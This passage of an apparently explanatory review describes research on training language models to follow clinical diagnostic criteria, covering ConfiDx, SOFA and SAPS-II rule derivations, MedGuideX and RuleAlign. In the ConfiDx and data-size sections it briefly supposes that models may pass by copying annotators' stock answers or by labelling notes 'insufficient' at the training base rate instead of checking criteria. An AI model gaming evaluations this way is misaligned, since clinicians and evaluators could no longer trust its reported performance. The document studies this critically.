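| Supporting evidence | diffuse brain swelling on a CT scan; INR of 1.6; symptoms for less than seven weeks | pH 7.20; bicarbonate 12; anion gap 27; base excess −13; lactate 11.4 | the same three findings as the reference, plus liver enzymes (ALT 2,705 and AST 4,966) and bilirubin of 1.6 |
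| Is the evidence sufficient? | no | yes | no |
| What is missing? | "No prior history of cirrhosis" | nothing | "No prior history of cirrhosis" |

The INR measures how slowly blood clots, and it rises when the liver makes too few clotting proteins. Brain swelling is a dangerous complication of liver failure, and the symptoms are recent enough for the failure to count as acute. The remaining condition is that the patient has no history of cirrhosis, or long-term scarring of the liver. There is not enough information in the note to tell whether this is met, so the diagnosis is not established, although acute liver failure is still the most likely explanation. A clinician could check earlier records or ask the family.

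The untrained model correctly said that the patient had severe metabolic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood, and the values it listed support that diagnosis. But it should have named the illness that caused the acidosis. It was arguably right that the evidence was sufficient for the diagnosis it gave, because diagnosing acidosis doesn't depend on evidence of cirrhosis. Some of the failures to recognise missing evidence may therefore be failures to consider the right disease.

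The trained model's answer is correct on every task, but it repeats one piece of evidence in the annotators' exact words, "developed the symptoms for less than 7 weeks". That wording resembles a diagnostic criterion more than a doctor's usual description of a patient. The model had probably seen the phrase in the reference answers for other notes about the same disease. It could also have learned from those answers that "No prior history of cirrhosis" is a common answer when a note about liver failure has something missing. When a disease has many training notes, it is hard to tell whether the model is repeating common answers or checking the criteria.

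### How training scores an answer

During training, a program compares the model's answer with the reference and calculates a number called the loss, which is higher for worse answers. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. For the diagnosis and the decision about sufficient evidence, Zhou and colleagues used cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct answer)

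The loss is about 0.11 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and about 2.30 if the probability is only 0.1, so confident mistakes lead to large corrections. When the answer has several words, the program averages the loss over them.

Explanations are harder to score because the model may list too many findings or too few. F1 penalizes both errors, since precision falls with every wrong finding and recall falls with every missing one. But ordinary F1 counts each finding as either included or not, so a small improvement in the model's probabilities usually leaves the score unchanged and gives no direction for adjusting the parameters.

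Soft F1 solves this by counting probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. Bouscarrat, Bonnefoy and colleagues (2021), in *AMU-EURANOVA at CASE 2021 Task 1*, give a clear definition from another field, where they trained a model to label words in news reports about protests. A finding that belongs in the answer adds its probability to the true positives and the rest to the false negatives. A finding that does not belong adds its probability to the false positives. Here is the calculation for the liver case, with invented probabilities:

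| Finding | In the reference? | Probability | True positive | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain swelling on CT | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| INR of 1.6 | yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Symptoms for under seven weeks | yes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Lactate of 11.4 | no | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Soft precision is 2.1 / 2.4 = 0.875 and soft recall is 2.1 / 3.0 = 0.70. Their harmonic mean is 0.778, so the loss is 1 − 0.778 = 0.222. If the probability for the third finding rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the loss falls to 0.211. Ordinary F1 with a cut-off at 0.5 would be 0.80 in both cases. ConfiDx writes explanations as text instead of labelling individual words, so its calculation must differ in detail, but the purpose is the same.

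### Base models and settings

Zhou and colleagues trained four existing models, each with 70 billion parameters. LLaMA-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1-70B (a smaller, Llama-based relative of DeepSeek's R1) are general models, while BioLLaMA-70B and Med42-70B had already had medical training. The researchers did not test smaller models because, they said, these often cannot process such long notes and are worse at following instructions.

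The researchers used LoRA adapters with a small rank of 8. A typical grid of parameters in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model is 8,192 by 8,192, or about 67 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter corrects it using two thin grids that together hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.2% as many. The scaling setting, alpha, was 16, which is twice the rank and so doubles the adapter's correction. Dropout was 0.05, so the program randomly switched off 5% of the adapter's inputs at each step to discourage memorisation.

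Training consisted of ten passes through the notes with a batch size of 4 and a maximum learning rate of 0.0001, reached after a warm-up over the first 1% of steps. It ran on ten Nvidia A100 processors. The researchers did not tune these settings further, so other choices might have produced better results.

### Results on the trained diseases

All four models improved on every task when tested on the 4,874 notes that Zhou and colleagues had kept out of training.

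| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 0.197 to 0.218 | more than 68% higher in relative terms |
| Share of incomplete notes recognised | 0.057 for the best model | 0.594 to 0.658 |
| F1 for recognising incomplete notes | 0.102 for the best model | 0.644 to 0.709 |
| Share of supporting evidence explained correctly | 0.446 (Med42) to 0.563 (DeepSeek) | about 0.64 (Med42) and 0.71 (DeepSeek) |
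| Share of missing evidence explained correctly | 0.017 on average | 0.214 to 0.245 |

The values after training for supporting evidence are calculated from the reported gains of 43.8% and 25.3%, assuming that these are relative.

The largest change was in recognising incomplete notes. Before training, even the best model found only about 140 of the roughly 2,437 incomplete notes in the test. Models also perform poorly at detecting omissions outside medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, that gave models both an original document and an edited copy. The models detected added text with an F1 of 86% to 99.5%, but did 56.9% worse on average at detecting deletions.

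After training, the best ConfiDx model found about 1,600 of the incomplete notes. Its F1 of 0.709 is less impressive, since a model that labeled every note uncertain would score 0.67. The reported 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.007, narrower than the roughly ±0.02 that a standard calculation gives for this number of incomplete notes. The gains in recognition are far larger than either margin.

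The trained models were much better at noticing that a note was incomplete than at explaining what was missing. They flagged roughly six in ten incomplete notes but gave less than a quarter of the correct explanations. The explanations matter because a clinician who sees only the word "uncertain" has to repeat the whole check, while one who learns that the note doesn't show whether the patient has cirrhosis knows what to look up. The gap also suggests that the models sometimes reached the right label without identifying the criterion that justified it.

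Zhou and colleagues also measured how closely the explanations resembled the references. Average scores rose by 96.7% on BERTScore and 63.4% on SentenceBert, which compare meaning by turning text into lists of numbers, and by 119.4% on METEOR, which is based on shared words and synonyms. Some of these gains may come from copying the annotators' style, as in the liver case, so they are weaker evidence of better medical reasoning than the counts of correct explanations.

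### Physicians' ratings

Physicians rated the explanations from LLaMA-3.1-70B and Med42-70B before and after training. Zhou and colleagues drew 100 test notes, half of them incomplete, to assess explanations of the evidence supporting a diagnosis, and 100 incomplete notes to assess explanations of missing evidence. Two physicians independently scored the explanations for each note from 1 to 5, and a third settled disagreements. A 5 for correctness meant the model had accurately given more than 80% of the reference explanations, and a 1 meant less than 20%.

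Correctness scores for supporting evidence were mostly 2 or 3 before training and 3 or 4 afterwards. Completeness improved less. Med42 scored 4 or 5 on 56 notes before training and 69 after.

When explaining what evidence was missing, the two untrained models received the lowest score on 69 and 75 of the 100 notes. After training, they scored above 2 on 50 and 53 notes, a large improvement that still left about half of the explanations at 1 or 2. The ratings measured agreement with the reference explanations, so they do not independently confirm that the references were right. Finding evidence that the annotation framework had overlooked would not have raised a model's score.

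### Amount and variety of training data

Zhou and colleagues ran two experiments with fewer notes. In one, they trained on only a fraction of the notes. In the other, they kept a fraction and duplicated it until the dataset was back to its original size. With a tenth of the notes, or about 1,700, the two experiments gave very different results.

| Training data | Correct diagnosis | Supporting evidence | Incomplete notes recognised |
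|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the notes | 0.239 | 0.541 | 0.147 |
| A tenth of the notes, duplicated to full size | 0.278 | 0.586 | 0.533 |

Training longer on the same small set of notes raised recognition of incomplete notes from 0.147 to 0.533, not far below the 0.594 to 0.658 reached with the full dataset. Most of the improvement on this measure therefore came from longer training rather than from more patients. Repetition improved diagnosis and supporting evidence much less.

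The models may learn the general habit of questioning the evidence from a fairly small set of notes, while learning to recognise diseases takes more variety. Or they may quickly learn just to answer "insufficient" about as often as that label appears in the training data. The published figures for these experiments include how many incomplete notes a model recognised but not how many complete notes it wrongly flagged, so either explanation could be right.

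Performance levelled off as the training set approached its full size, so adding more notes of the same kind would probably help little. The researchers kept the proportion of notes for each disease the same, so every version of the training data included all twelve diseases. "Diversity" here therefore refers to the variety of patients. The experiment did not test whether training on twelve diseases produces a more transferable skill than training on six. That question matters more for a method meant to work on diseases without labelled notes.

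In a third experiment, the researchers removed the training objective for one task at a time and measured the effect on six scores. They report that each objective contributed to overall performance, which supports teaching the tasks together. The experiment did not vary how the program scored the tasks, so it does not show whether soft F1 worked better than cross-entropy would have.

### Comparison with commercial models

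Privacy rules generally prevent researchers from sending hospital notes to commercial models, so Zhou and colleagues tested the models on 20 published case reports from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. GPT-4o, o1 and three other large models averaged 0.52 on these reports, even though they had the criteria. The 70-billion-parameter models without fine-tuning averaged 0.40, and the ConfiDx models scored between 0.80 and 0.90, or 16 to 18 reports out of 20. ConfiDx also did better than all five large models on another 15 reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

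The models made the same kind of error as in the liver case. DeepSeek-R1 accepted a diagnosis of primary biliary cholangitis, a bile duct disease, although the report did not meet the criteria and autoimmune hepatitis was also possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted a diagnosis of cardiac arrest in a case that might have been syncope (fainting).

The comparison used only 20 reports. DeepSeek-R1 got 13 right, and the three-report difference between it and the weakest ConfiDx model could easily be chance. ConfiDx had also been trained on thousands of notes with the same kind of label, while the commercial models were given no examples. The result shows that training can make a 70-billion-parameter model much better at this judgement, but not that the larger models couldn't learn it.

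It is also a historical result. GPT-4o also did poorly in other tests of missing information. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), it chose "insufficient information" in only 38% of cases after the researchers removed the correct answer from the options. That test is a weak guide to criterion-following, though, because the researchers didn't remove any of the patient's evidence.

Newer models appear more cautious. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations and tested whether models would detect the missing information. A panel of four language models judged that Claude Opus 4.8 gave an overconfident answer about 8% of the time, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 roughly a quarter of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 30%. On 100 exam questions with the patient description removed, the four models still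 picked a medical answer 10% to 20% of the time, even though one option was that there was not enough information.

Human raters accepted fewer answers than the panel did. In a sample of 50 answers to the shortened conversations, the stricter of two independent clinicians considered 52% appropriate, while the model judges accepted 66% to 84%. None of these tests supplied diagnostic criteria, so they do not predict how a 2026 model would score on the case reports that Zhou and colleagues used. But they make the early-2025 average of 0.52 a poor estimate of what current models can do.

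### Masked notes and incomplete records

In *The value of doubt*, a commentary on ConfiDx, Sui, Rosen and colleagues (2026) argue that training models to recognise when data are limited makes them more useful in the clinic. Whether this is true depends partly on how closely notes with deleted evidence resemble the incomplete records clinicians deal with.

Masked notes differ from real incomplete records because the patients did have the disease and the researchers hid evidence that existed. When a real record lacks a test result, the test might have come back normal and pointed to another diagnosis. ConfiDx's training data therefore included few criteria that the evidence contradicts, and its labels do not separate these from undocumented criteria. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) does separate them, and also grades each criterion by its importance to the diagnosis. A model trained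 on such labels could learn when to reject a diagnosis as well as when to ask for more evidence.

Clinicians also express their doubts in words. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 9,184 expressions of certainty or doubt from 1,200 clinical documents, many of them from MIMIC-IV. Examples include "possible pneumonia" and "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded". Doctors waiting for a result often write this way, and may list pending tests. Masking removes a finding but does not rewrite the rest of the note, so a masked note can lack evidence but keep the wording of a doctor who had already reached a conclusion.

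Real records might be easier for a model when they state the doctor's doubt, because the doctor has already pointed out the problem. But when Du and colleagues asked three models to summarise or simplify the documents, without telling them to keep the uncertainty, the models preserved its original level less than half the time. They turned about two in five expressions of uncertainty into definite statements. ConfiDx's results on masked notes do not show whether it would handle written doubt any better.

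Deletion can also leave clues that let a model detect missing text without any medical reasoning. Of the 33 shortened prompts Afrasyab checked, 24 broke off in the middle of a word. Fourteen of the 33 were also still answerable. Zhou and colleagues used diagnostic criteria to choose what to remove, which should be far more precise than cutting a message in half, but a gap in a sentence or a treatment plan that refers to a deleted result could still help a model spot a masked note. Researchers could check for this by deleting irrelevant sentences from complete notes in the same way. If a trained model then called those notes uncertain, it would be reacting to the deletion.

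Gaps in real patient notes also follow patterns. A whole category of information may be missing because a laboratory was closed or the patient was too ill to give a history. *MedClarify* (2026) imitates this by removing one category at a time, such as symptoms, laboratory tests or imaging, and reports that diagnostic accuracy falls. Other information is missing because nobody asked the patient for it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which models did not become more cautious as the histories became sparser.

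A model trained on an even split of complete and incomplete notes could raise too many false alarms where gaps are rarer. Half of the ConfiDx notes were incomplete, compared with 13.6% of visits in the primary care survey that Zhou and colleagues cite. An even split is realistic in some settings, as they also cite a study in which nearly 48% of psychiatric emergency cases lacked a sufficient physical examination.

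Finally, the masked notes appear to be largely hospital summaries, written after doctors had worked out what was wrong, while clinicians need help with uncertainty earlier, when results are still arriving. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) reports that language models often diagnose complete cases well but struggle when they have to gather the evidence as they go. A test of ConfiDx closer to clinical use would take notes from the first day of an admission and ask clinicians to judge each criterion from what was known at that point.

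## Training on generated rule derivations and executable guidelines

Labelling patient notes by hand is slow, but a program can produce the labels when a rule depends only on numbers that a hospital already stores. The program applies the rule to each patient's data and writes out every step in words, and researchers then train a language model on these steps. The same program can grade the model's steps, so researchers don't need annotators for that either.

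*Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler, 2025) used this method to teach a small model three rules from intensive care. A later project, MedGuideX, used a language model to turn thousands of guideline recommendations into programs. In both cases, the trained model can only be as faithful to the medical rule as the program that produced its training data.

### Three intensive-care rules

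SOFA, the organ-failure score, adds up 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, based on each system's worst measurements over 24 hours. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when doctors suspect an infection and the total SOFA score rises by at least two points.

SAPS-II estimates the risk of dying in hospital. It gives points for 12 measurements, age, type of admission and three chronic diseases, then converts the total into a probability:

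logit = −7.7631 + 0.0737 × score + 0.9971 × ln(score + 1)

probability = e^logit / (1 + e^logit)

For a patient with 37 points, the logit is −1.409 and the probability of death is 0.196.

The patient data came from MIMIC-III, an older database of intensive-care records from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. Staniek and colleagues split 44,858 stays by patient, so nobody was in both the training and test sets, then sampled 15,000 examples for training and 3,000 for testing. For the sepsis task, each example listed a day of measurements, and the model had to predict whether the patient would be septic the next day. The reference answer calculated SOFA for the current day, forecast the next day's measurements, calculated SOFA again and drew a conclusion. The researchers wrote the template for these answers by hand, and Claude wrote the code for the SAPS-II version.

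They trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using LoRA adapters. One training run took 60 hours on a single A100 processor.

### One SOFA calculation

One training example describes a 75-year-old man with a suspected infection. The input is a long list of timed readings, such as a blood pressure of 105/49 about 22 hours earlier. SOFA uses mean arterial pressure, which is roughly (systolic + 2 × diastolic) / 3, or 67.7 for this reading. The model must calculate this for every reading and find the lowest, which is 55.3.

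| Organ system | Current day | Points | Next day | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous system | coma scale 4 + 6 + 1 = 11 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Heart and circulation | lowest mean pressure 55.3, no drugs to raise it | 1 | 65.3, no drugs | 1 |
| Lungs | blood oxygen 100 / inhaled fraction 0.5 = 200 | 2 | 200 | 2 |
| Clotting | platelets 310 | 0 | 310 | 0 |
| Liver | bilirubin 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kidneys | creatinine 0.4, urine 1,095 ml | 0 | creatinine 0.4, urine 150 ml | 4 |
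| Total | | 5 | | 9 |

A Glasgow Coma Scale score of 10 to 12 adds two points, as does a PaO2/FiO2 ratio from 200 to just under 300. A mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg adds one point, and urine output below 200 ml in a day adds four. The total rises from 5 to 9 and doctors suspect an infection, so the patient meets the definition of sepsis.

The entire rise comes from the urine measurement. Creatinine, a waste product that usually builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, stays at 0.4. If staff recorded only part of the second day's urine, the calculation would still follow the rule but the diagnosis could be wrong.

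### Derivation correctness and value correctness

The answers use fixed wording, so a program can extract the numbers and check them to within 5%. Derivation correctness is the share of steps that follow from the preceding step under the rule. If the model misreads the man's coma score as 13 and gives one point, giving the point still counts as a correct step, because the rule assigns one point to a score of 13.

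Value correctness compares each number with the one calculated from the patient's real measurements. Here the misread coma score counts as wrong, and so does the one point based on it. An early mistake can therefore lower value correctness all the way to the final diagnosis.

Derivation correctness can overstate a model's ability when the model forecasts the next day. A model that copies today's values and concludes that nothing has changed is consistent, but it avoids the difficult part of the rule. Staniek and colleagues therefore also measured forced derivation correctness, for which they supplied the correct reasoning up to the last measurement for an organ system and had the model continue.

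All three measures assess only what the model writes. As the researchers acknowledge, a correct written derivation does not prove that the model used it to reach its answer.

### Results against untrained models

Staniek and colleagues compared the trained model with larger models, medical models and reasoning models. They gave the comparison models one-shot prompts with the rule and one worked example. In this table, the first two result columns show derivation correctness and the next two show value correctness.

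| Model | SOFA total follows from its parts | SAPS-II total follows from its parts | Current SOFA total is right | Next-day SOFA total is right | Next-day sepsis F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.543 | 0.532 | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.231 |
| Llama 70B | 0.893 | 0.322 | 0.236 | 0.176 | 0.108 |
| Me-LLaMA 8B (medical) | 0.777 | 0.597 | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.220 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (reasoning) | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.059 | 0.042 |
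| Qwen3.6-27B (reasoning) | 0.800 | 0.222 | 0.441 | 0.219 | 0.101 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.203 | 0.254 |

The trained model's derivation correctness was above 0.96 at every step of all three rules. Replacing the model's own earlier steps with the correct ones barely changed these scores, but it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score for the sepsis conclusion from 0.972 to 0.684.

The untrained models made many of their mistakes before applying the rule. In the SOFA task, none of them found the lowest mean blood pressure in more than 32% of cases, or added up the day's urine correctly in more than 29%. After training, Llama 8B got the blood pressure right in 99% of cases and the urine total in 97%. Other mistakes concerned the rule itself. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model that the researchers tested separately, described a rise from 4 to 6 as one point, then decided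 that a suspected infection was enough for sepsis anyway.

Some of the gap may come from the test, however, because the SAPS-II prompt is inconsistent. It gives 16 points for ages 70 to 74, but its worked example gives a 70-year-old woman 15. The untrained models read the patient's age correctly at least 90% of the time, yet none got the age points right in more than 20% of cases. The inconsistency probably explains many of the age-point errors, and it would also make the SAPS-II totals wrong.

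The lung scores have a similar problem. Under the published SOFA rule, only patients on breathing support can get three or four points for their lungs. Staniek and colleagues did not know what kind of ventilation patients had, and the worked example in their sepsis prompt gives three points without mentioning ventilation. A model that required evidence of ventilation could have been marked wrong for following the published rule. Qwen3.6-27B had a derivation correctness of 0.983 for the nervous system but only 0.449 for the lungs.

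The models also had very unequal practice, since the fine-tuned model learned from 15,000 examples and the others were given one. Prompts with several examples would have exceeded some models' limits, and the researchers did not fine-tune any of the comparison models. The results show the value of training on the specific task, as the researchers say, but not that a small model is better at following rules in general.

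### Why forecasting failed

The trained model calculated 97.9% of current SOFA totals correctly but only 20.3% of next-day totals. Its derivations were still almost perfect, but it did poorly on next-day totals because it had to guess the next day's measurements before applying the rule.

Staniek and colleagues added a separate forecasting model. Putting its predictions in the prompt raised the F1 for sepsis from 0.254 to 0.272, and training the two models together raised it to 0.309, their best result. Accuracy would be misleading here because only 7.3% of the test cases were septic.

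Writing out the rule did little to improve or worsen the forecasts, since methods that skipped the derivation did about as well. A version of the joint model that predicted only the sepsis label had an F1 of 0.277, and XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.300 to 0.332. The results for the current day are a better measure of criterion-following, because most diagnostic criteria apply to findings already in the record.

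### Exceptions and unseen disease codes

SOFA can count a chronic illness as a new organ failure, so Staniek and colleagues added exceptions based on medical literature. For example, patients with leukaemia or lymphoma automatically got four points for clotting. Patients on dialysis or similar treatments got four for the kidneys, and those with chronic kidney disease got two to four, depending on its stage. Serious liver disease scored two for the liver, and dementia scored two for the nervous system.

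In a second version of the case, the 75-year-old man has lymphoma and chronic liver disease and is on dialysis. His kidney score is already at the maximum, so the drop in urine output no longer raises his total, which is 15 on both days. The reference answer therefore changes to "no sepsis".

After training on such cases, the model calculated 97.9% of current totals correctly, compared with 40.7% for the best untrained model. But the prompts did not state the exceptions, and their one example covered only kidney disease, lymphoma and dialysis. Nothing in them indicated that a code for liver disease should count as two points. The result shows that the model can learn unwritten exceptions from many examples, which is different from following a written rule more carefully.

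To test the model on unseen codes, the researchers invented a simpler set of exceptions. They randomly assigned disease codes to patients, and each code raised the score of one organ system to the maximum. The model trained on 11 codes, and the test added five new ones from the same groups. For the lungs, for example, it trained on J40, J41 and J42 and was tested on J44.9. Derivation correctness for the SOFA total stayed at 1.000 on both days.

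This is a narrow form of generalisation. The exceptions stayed the same, and the new codes looked like the old ones, so a model could match them by their first characters. Only about 900 of the 3,001 cases in this test had a new code. Staniek and colleagues also reported derivation correctness only for the total. If they calculated it as in their main results, it checks whether the total is the sum of the six parts, so a model that missed the exception but added correctly would still score 1.000. Separate scores for the affected organs would show whether the model had applied the exceptions.

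### Why not use a calculator?

An ordinary program can calculate SOFA perfectly. Staniek and colleagues train a language model to do it so that a doctor could correct the model's answers to suit local patients when there is no agreed rule about which conditions should change the score. The model would learn from these corrections and continue to write out its reasoning.

This would be useful, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers had no corrections from doctors, so they simulated them with a fixed list that a program could also apply perfectly.

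For rules that are already written down, a calculator is a strong alternative. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 55 medical calculators on 1,100 cases. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned to give the answer directly was 69.5% accurate. When the model only extracted the values and a program did the calculation, accuracy rose to 86.7%. With the program's help, the model reached 83.7% even without fine-tuning, so most of the improvement didn't depend on fine-tuning.

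The calculators, which GPT-5.5 had written, also contained errors. Of the 146 remaining errors, Zhong and colleagues traced 80 to extraction and 66 to the calculators. In one case, a calculator searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", confused the two drugs and calculated a dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg.

Separating the steps makes such errors easier to find. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) does this for medical calculations by grading the choice of formula, the extracted values and the arithmetic separately. The VerClin system, described in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026), goes further by running guideline rules as programs while answering a question.

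### How MedGuideX turns guidelines into training cases

SOFA is unusually easy to program because it consists of numbers and thresholds. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to guidelines written in ordinary prose. It starts with a public collection of 37,970 documents and keeps 841 from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the medical database PubMed.

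GPT-5.4 extracted recommendations from these documents and turned each into a decision tree, in which every branch tests a condition and every endpoint gives an action. It also checked these trees for missing branches and unclear conditions. A conventional program then converted the trees into Python functions.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Guideline documents | 841 |
| Candidate recommendations | 4,750 |
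| Recommendations kept | 3,796 |
| Decision trees that passed the checks | 2,800 |
| Working functions | 2,793 |
| Factual training questions | 4,963 |
| Counterfactual training questions | 5,028 |

For each factual question, the researchers chose a value for every variable in a function and ran the function to get the correct action. They made sure the questions covered all the conditions and that "no action" was not too common an answer. GPT-5.4 then wrote an explanation based on the branches the function had followed.

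A counterfactual question changes one fact about the patient and hides another. Suppose a rule refers patients to a specialist if they are 65 or older and have severely reduced kidney function. The question describes a 70-year-old who was referred, but omits the patient's kidney function. The model must work out what would happen if the patient were 60. It has to infer that kidney function is severely reduced, change the age and apply the rule again, which leads to no referral. The researchers kept only questions where the change altered the output.

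Shen and colleagues trained two general models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, in two stages. The first stage used an equal mixture of factual and counterfactual questions with written explanations. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the models generated 24 answers to each factual question. A correct final action scored 1, a wrong one 0 and a badly formatted answer −1. The training questions included the guideline function, so training covered applying a supplied rule as well as learning its content.

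### Benchmark results

The researchers tested the models on four sets of medical questions, without giving them the guideline functions.

| Benchmark | Task | Qwen3.5-9B | MedGuideX-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCaseReasoning | diagnose published cases | 32.7% | 41.4% |
| MedQA | answer exam questions | 73.2% | 80.1% |
| MIMIC-CDM-FI | diagnose abdominal pain from full records | 81.6% | 85.2% |
| ER-Reason | diagnose emergency patients | 25.7% | 28.7% |
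| Average | | 53.3% | 58.9% |

The smaller MedGuideX-4B averaged 55.2%, higher than the untrained 9B model. GPT-5.0 was ahead of both, at 65.3%. On MedCaseReasoning, training corrected 133 of the 9B model's wrong answers but made 55 right answers wrong.

The tests turned off Qwen's thinking mode and limited answers to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). Training may have taught the model to reason well within these limits, and the untrained model might have done better without them.

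These benchmarks grade only the final answer, but Shen and colleagues also evaluated the reasoning. MedGuideX-9B covered 62.8% of the steps that clinicians had written for the MedCaseReasoning cases, compared with 50.8% for GPT-5.0. Two physicians preferred its explanations, but the researchers had deliberately chosen cases in which those explanations were good. MedGuideX also chose the right action more often than its base model on guidelines kept out of training.

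### What the programs contributed

To test whether the programs mattered, Shen and colleagues made a second training set with the same questions, but had GPT-5.4 read the guideline and answer without running a function. They trained the 9B model on each set in 15 different ways. The model trained on the program-generated answers did better every time on both benchmarks they used for this comparison.

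| Best training schedule | Gain on MedCaseReasoning | Gain on MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written by GPT-5.4 | 6.5 points | 5.6 points |
| Answers calculated by the functions | 8.7 points | 6.9 points |

The programs helped consistently, but the directly written answers produced about three-quarters of the gain on MedCaseReasoning and four-fifths on MedQA. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from practising on guideline questions, whether or not the answers are exact.

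Reinforcement learning raised scores more than supervised training on written explanations. On MedCaseReasoning, supervised training on a mix of factual and counterfactual questions added 2.1 points, reinforcement learning on factual questions added 6.2, and using both added 8.7. Counterfactual questions were most useful when mixed into the supervised stage. Using them in place of factual questions for reinforcement learning as well reduced the total gain to 6.0 points.

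Training on the raw text of the guidelines lowered the 9B model's average from 53.3% to 48.5%. This agrees with the small gains that Li and colleagues found when they trained models on the text of cancer decision trees. Adding a reward from a language model that judged whether the reasoning followed a guideline didn't help either. The average was 56.2%, compared with 58.9% from checking only the final action.

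### Faithfulness to the source guideline

Shen and colleagues reran their functions for all 9,991 training questions and reproduced every stored output. This shows that the labels match the functions, but the functions may still misrepresent the guidelines. GPT-5.4 both wrote and checked the decision trees, so the same misunderstanding could have affected both steps.

The researchers found one such error in a recommendation about collecting urine from children. The guideline calls for a catheter if staff can't reliably get a clean sample without one, but the function could recommend both methods at once. Correcting the error changed a reference answer in four of the rule's six counterfactual questions. The diabetes rule correctly included the four diagnostic criteria and the requirement for repeat testing. These were selected checks, so they don't give an error rate for the 2,793 functions.

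In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of how common such errors can be. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to turn British guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into logical rules, then asked three clinicians to compare each rule with the original. All the rules ran without errors, but the clinicians judged only about 55% of the lung cancer translations fully correct, or 58% with a simpler method. The pancreatic cancer rules were better, perhaps because the examples in the prompt came from that guideline.

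Most mistakes were omissions. A rule might leave out the word "urgent" or the instruction to do a scan before a procedure to drain the bile duct. Invented content was rare. Gupta and colleagues conclude that experts still need to review the rules. The percentages don't transfer directly to MedGuideX, which used a different model and discarded many recommendations, but they show that a program that runs can easily leave out parts of the guideline.

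Guideline programs written by newer models still need this review. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes programs written by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers compared these programs with the source documents, but they state that their checks are not independent clinical validation.

### Missing information in generated cases

Programs usually need a value for every variable, which makes it easy to confuse "undocumented" with "absent". Staniek and colleagues gave an organ system zero points when there was no value from which to calculate its score. A patient who never had a bilirubin test could therefore get the same liver score as one with a normal result. Gupta and colleagues generated logical rules that also treat any missing fact as false, and they warn that this could lead to wrong recommendations when hospital records are incomplete.

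MedGuideX's factual questions avoid the problem by supplying all the information. Its counterfactual questions omit a value that the model is supposed to work out, but this isn't always possible. In 1,123 of the 4,623 questions with a hidden yes-or-no fact, both "yes" and "no" fitted the original outcome, but the training answer still gave one of them. Both led to the same final action, so the final labels were right, but the explanations presented a guess as a deduction. A model that follows diagnostic criteria should instead say that the evidence does not settle the question.

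Sometimes the missing value also changes the outcome. One rule takes effect when an intensive-care unit has three times its usual number of patients. If the rule does not apply to a unit with 30 patients, the unit's usual number could be 12 or 13. If the unit then has 36 patients, the rule applies if the usual number is 12 but not if it is 13, so the correct answer is that there is not enough information.

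Programs could generate this kind of training case too. They would run the rule with every possible value of the missing item and label the case "undetermined" if the results differed. Shen and colleagues used a similar procedure to find the ambiguous questions in their data, but they trained the published models on the original versions.

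## Training with preference pairs and rewards based on guidelines

Supervised fine-tuning needs a reference answer for every training example. This works well for a SOFA total, but a doctor interviewing a patient can often choose among several good questions, and a correct explanation can take many forms. Researchers can instead train a model on comparisons between answers or on scores for the answers it writes. The guideline then determines which answer is better or how many points an answer earns.

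Comparisons also address a weakness of supervised fine-tuning. *CheXalign* (2024), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, describes an experiment in which Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a model on good answers and found that bad answers became more likely too, probably because the two shared much of their wording. Preference learning trains the model to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

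### Diagnostic rules for urology

In *RuleAlign*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to build preference pairs from diagnostic rules. They wrote one rule for each of 32 urological diseases, and urology specialists reviewed them all. Each rule sets the order of the consultation (symptoms, examination results, medical history, then diagnosis) and lists the most important symptoms, tests and history for that disease. The rules cover what evidence to look for, but not how much is enough to diagnose the disease.

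The training data came from an existing set of urology questions and diagnoses. GPT-4 Turbo turned each question into a dialogue between a doctor and a patient, then rewrote the dialogue to follow the rule for the diagnosed disease. This produced 2,267 dialogues for training and 107 for testing. Experts checked 100 dialogues and passed nearly 70%, so almost a third of the training dialogues may be incomplete or illogical.

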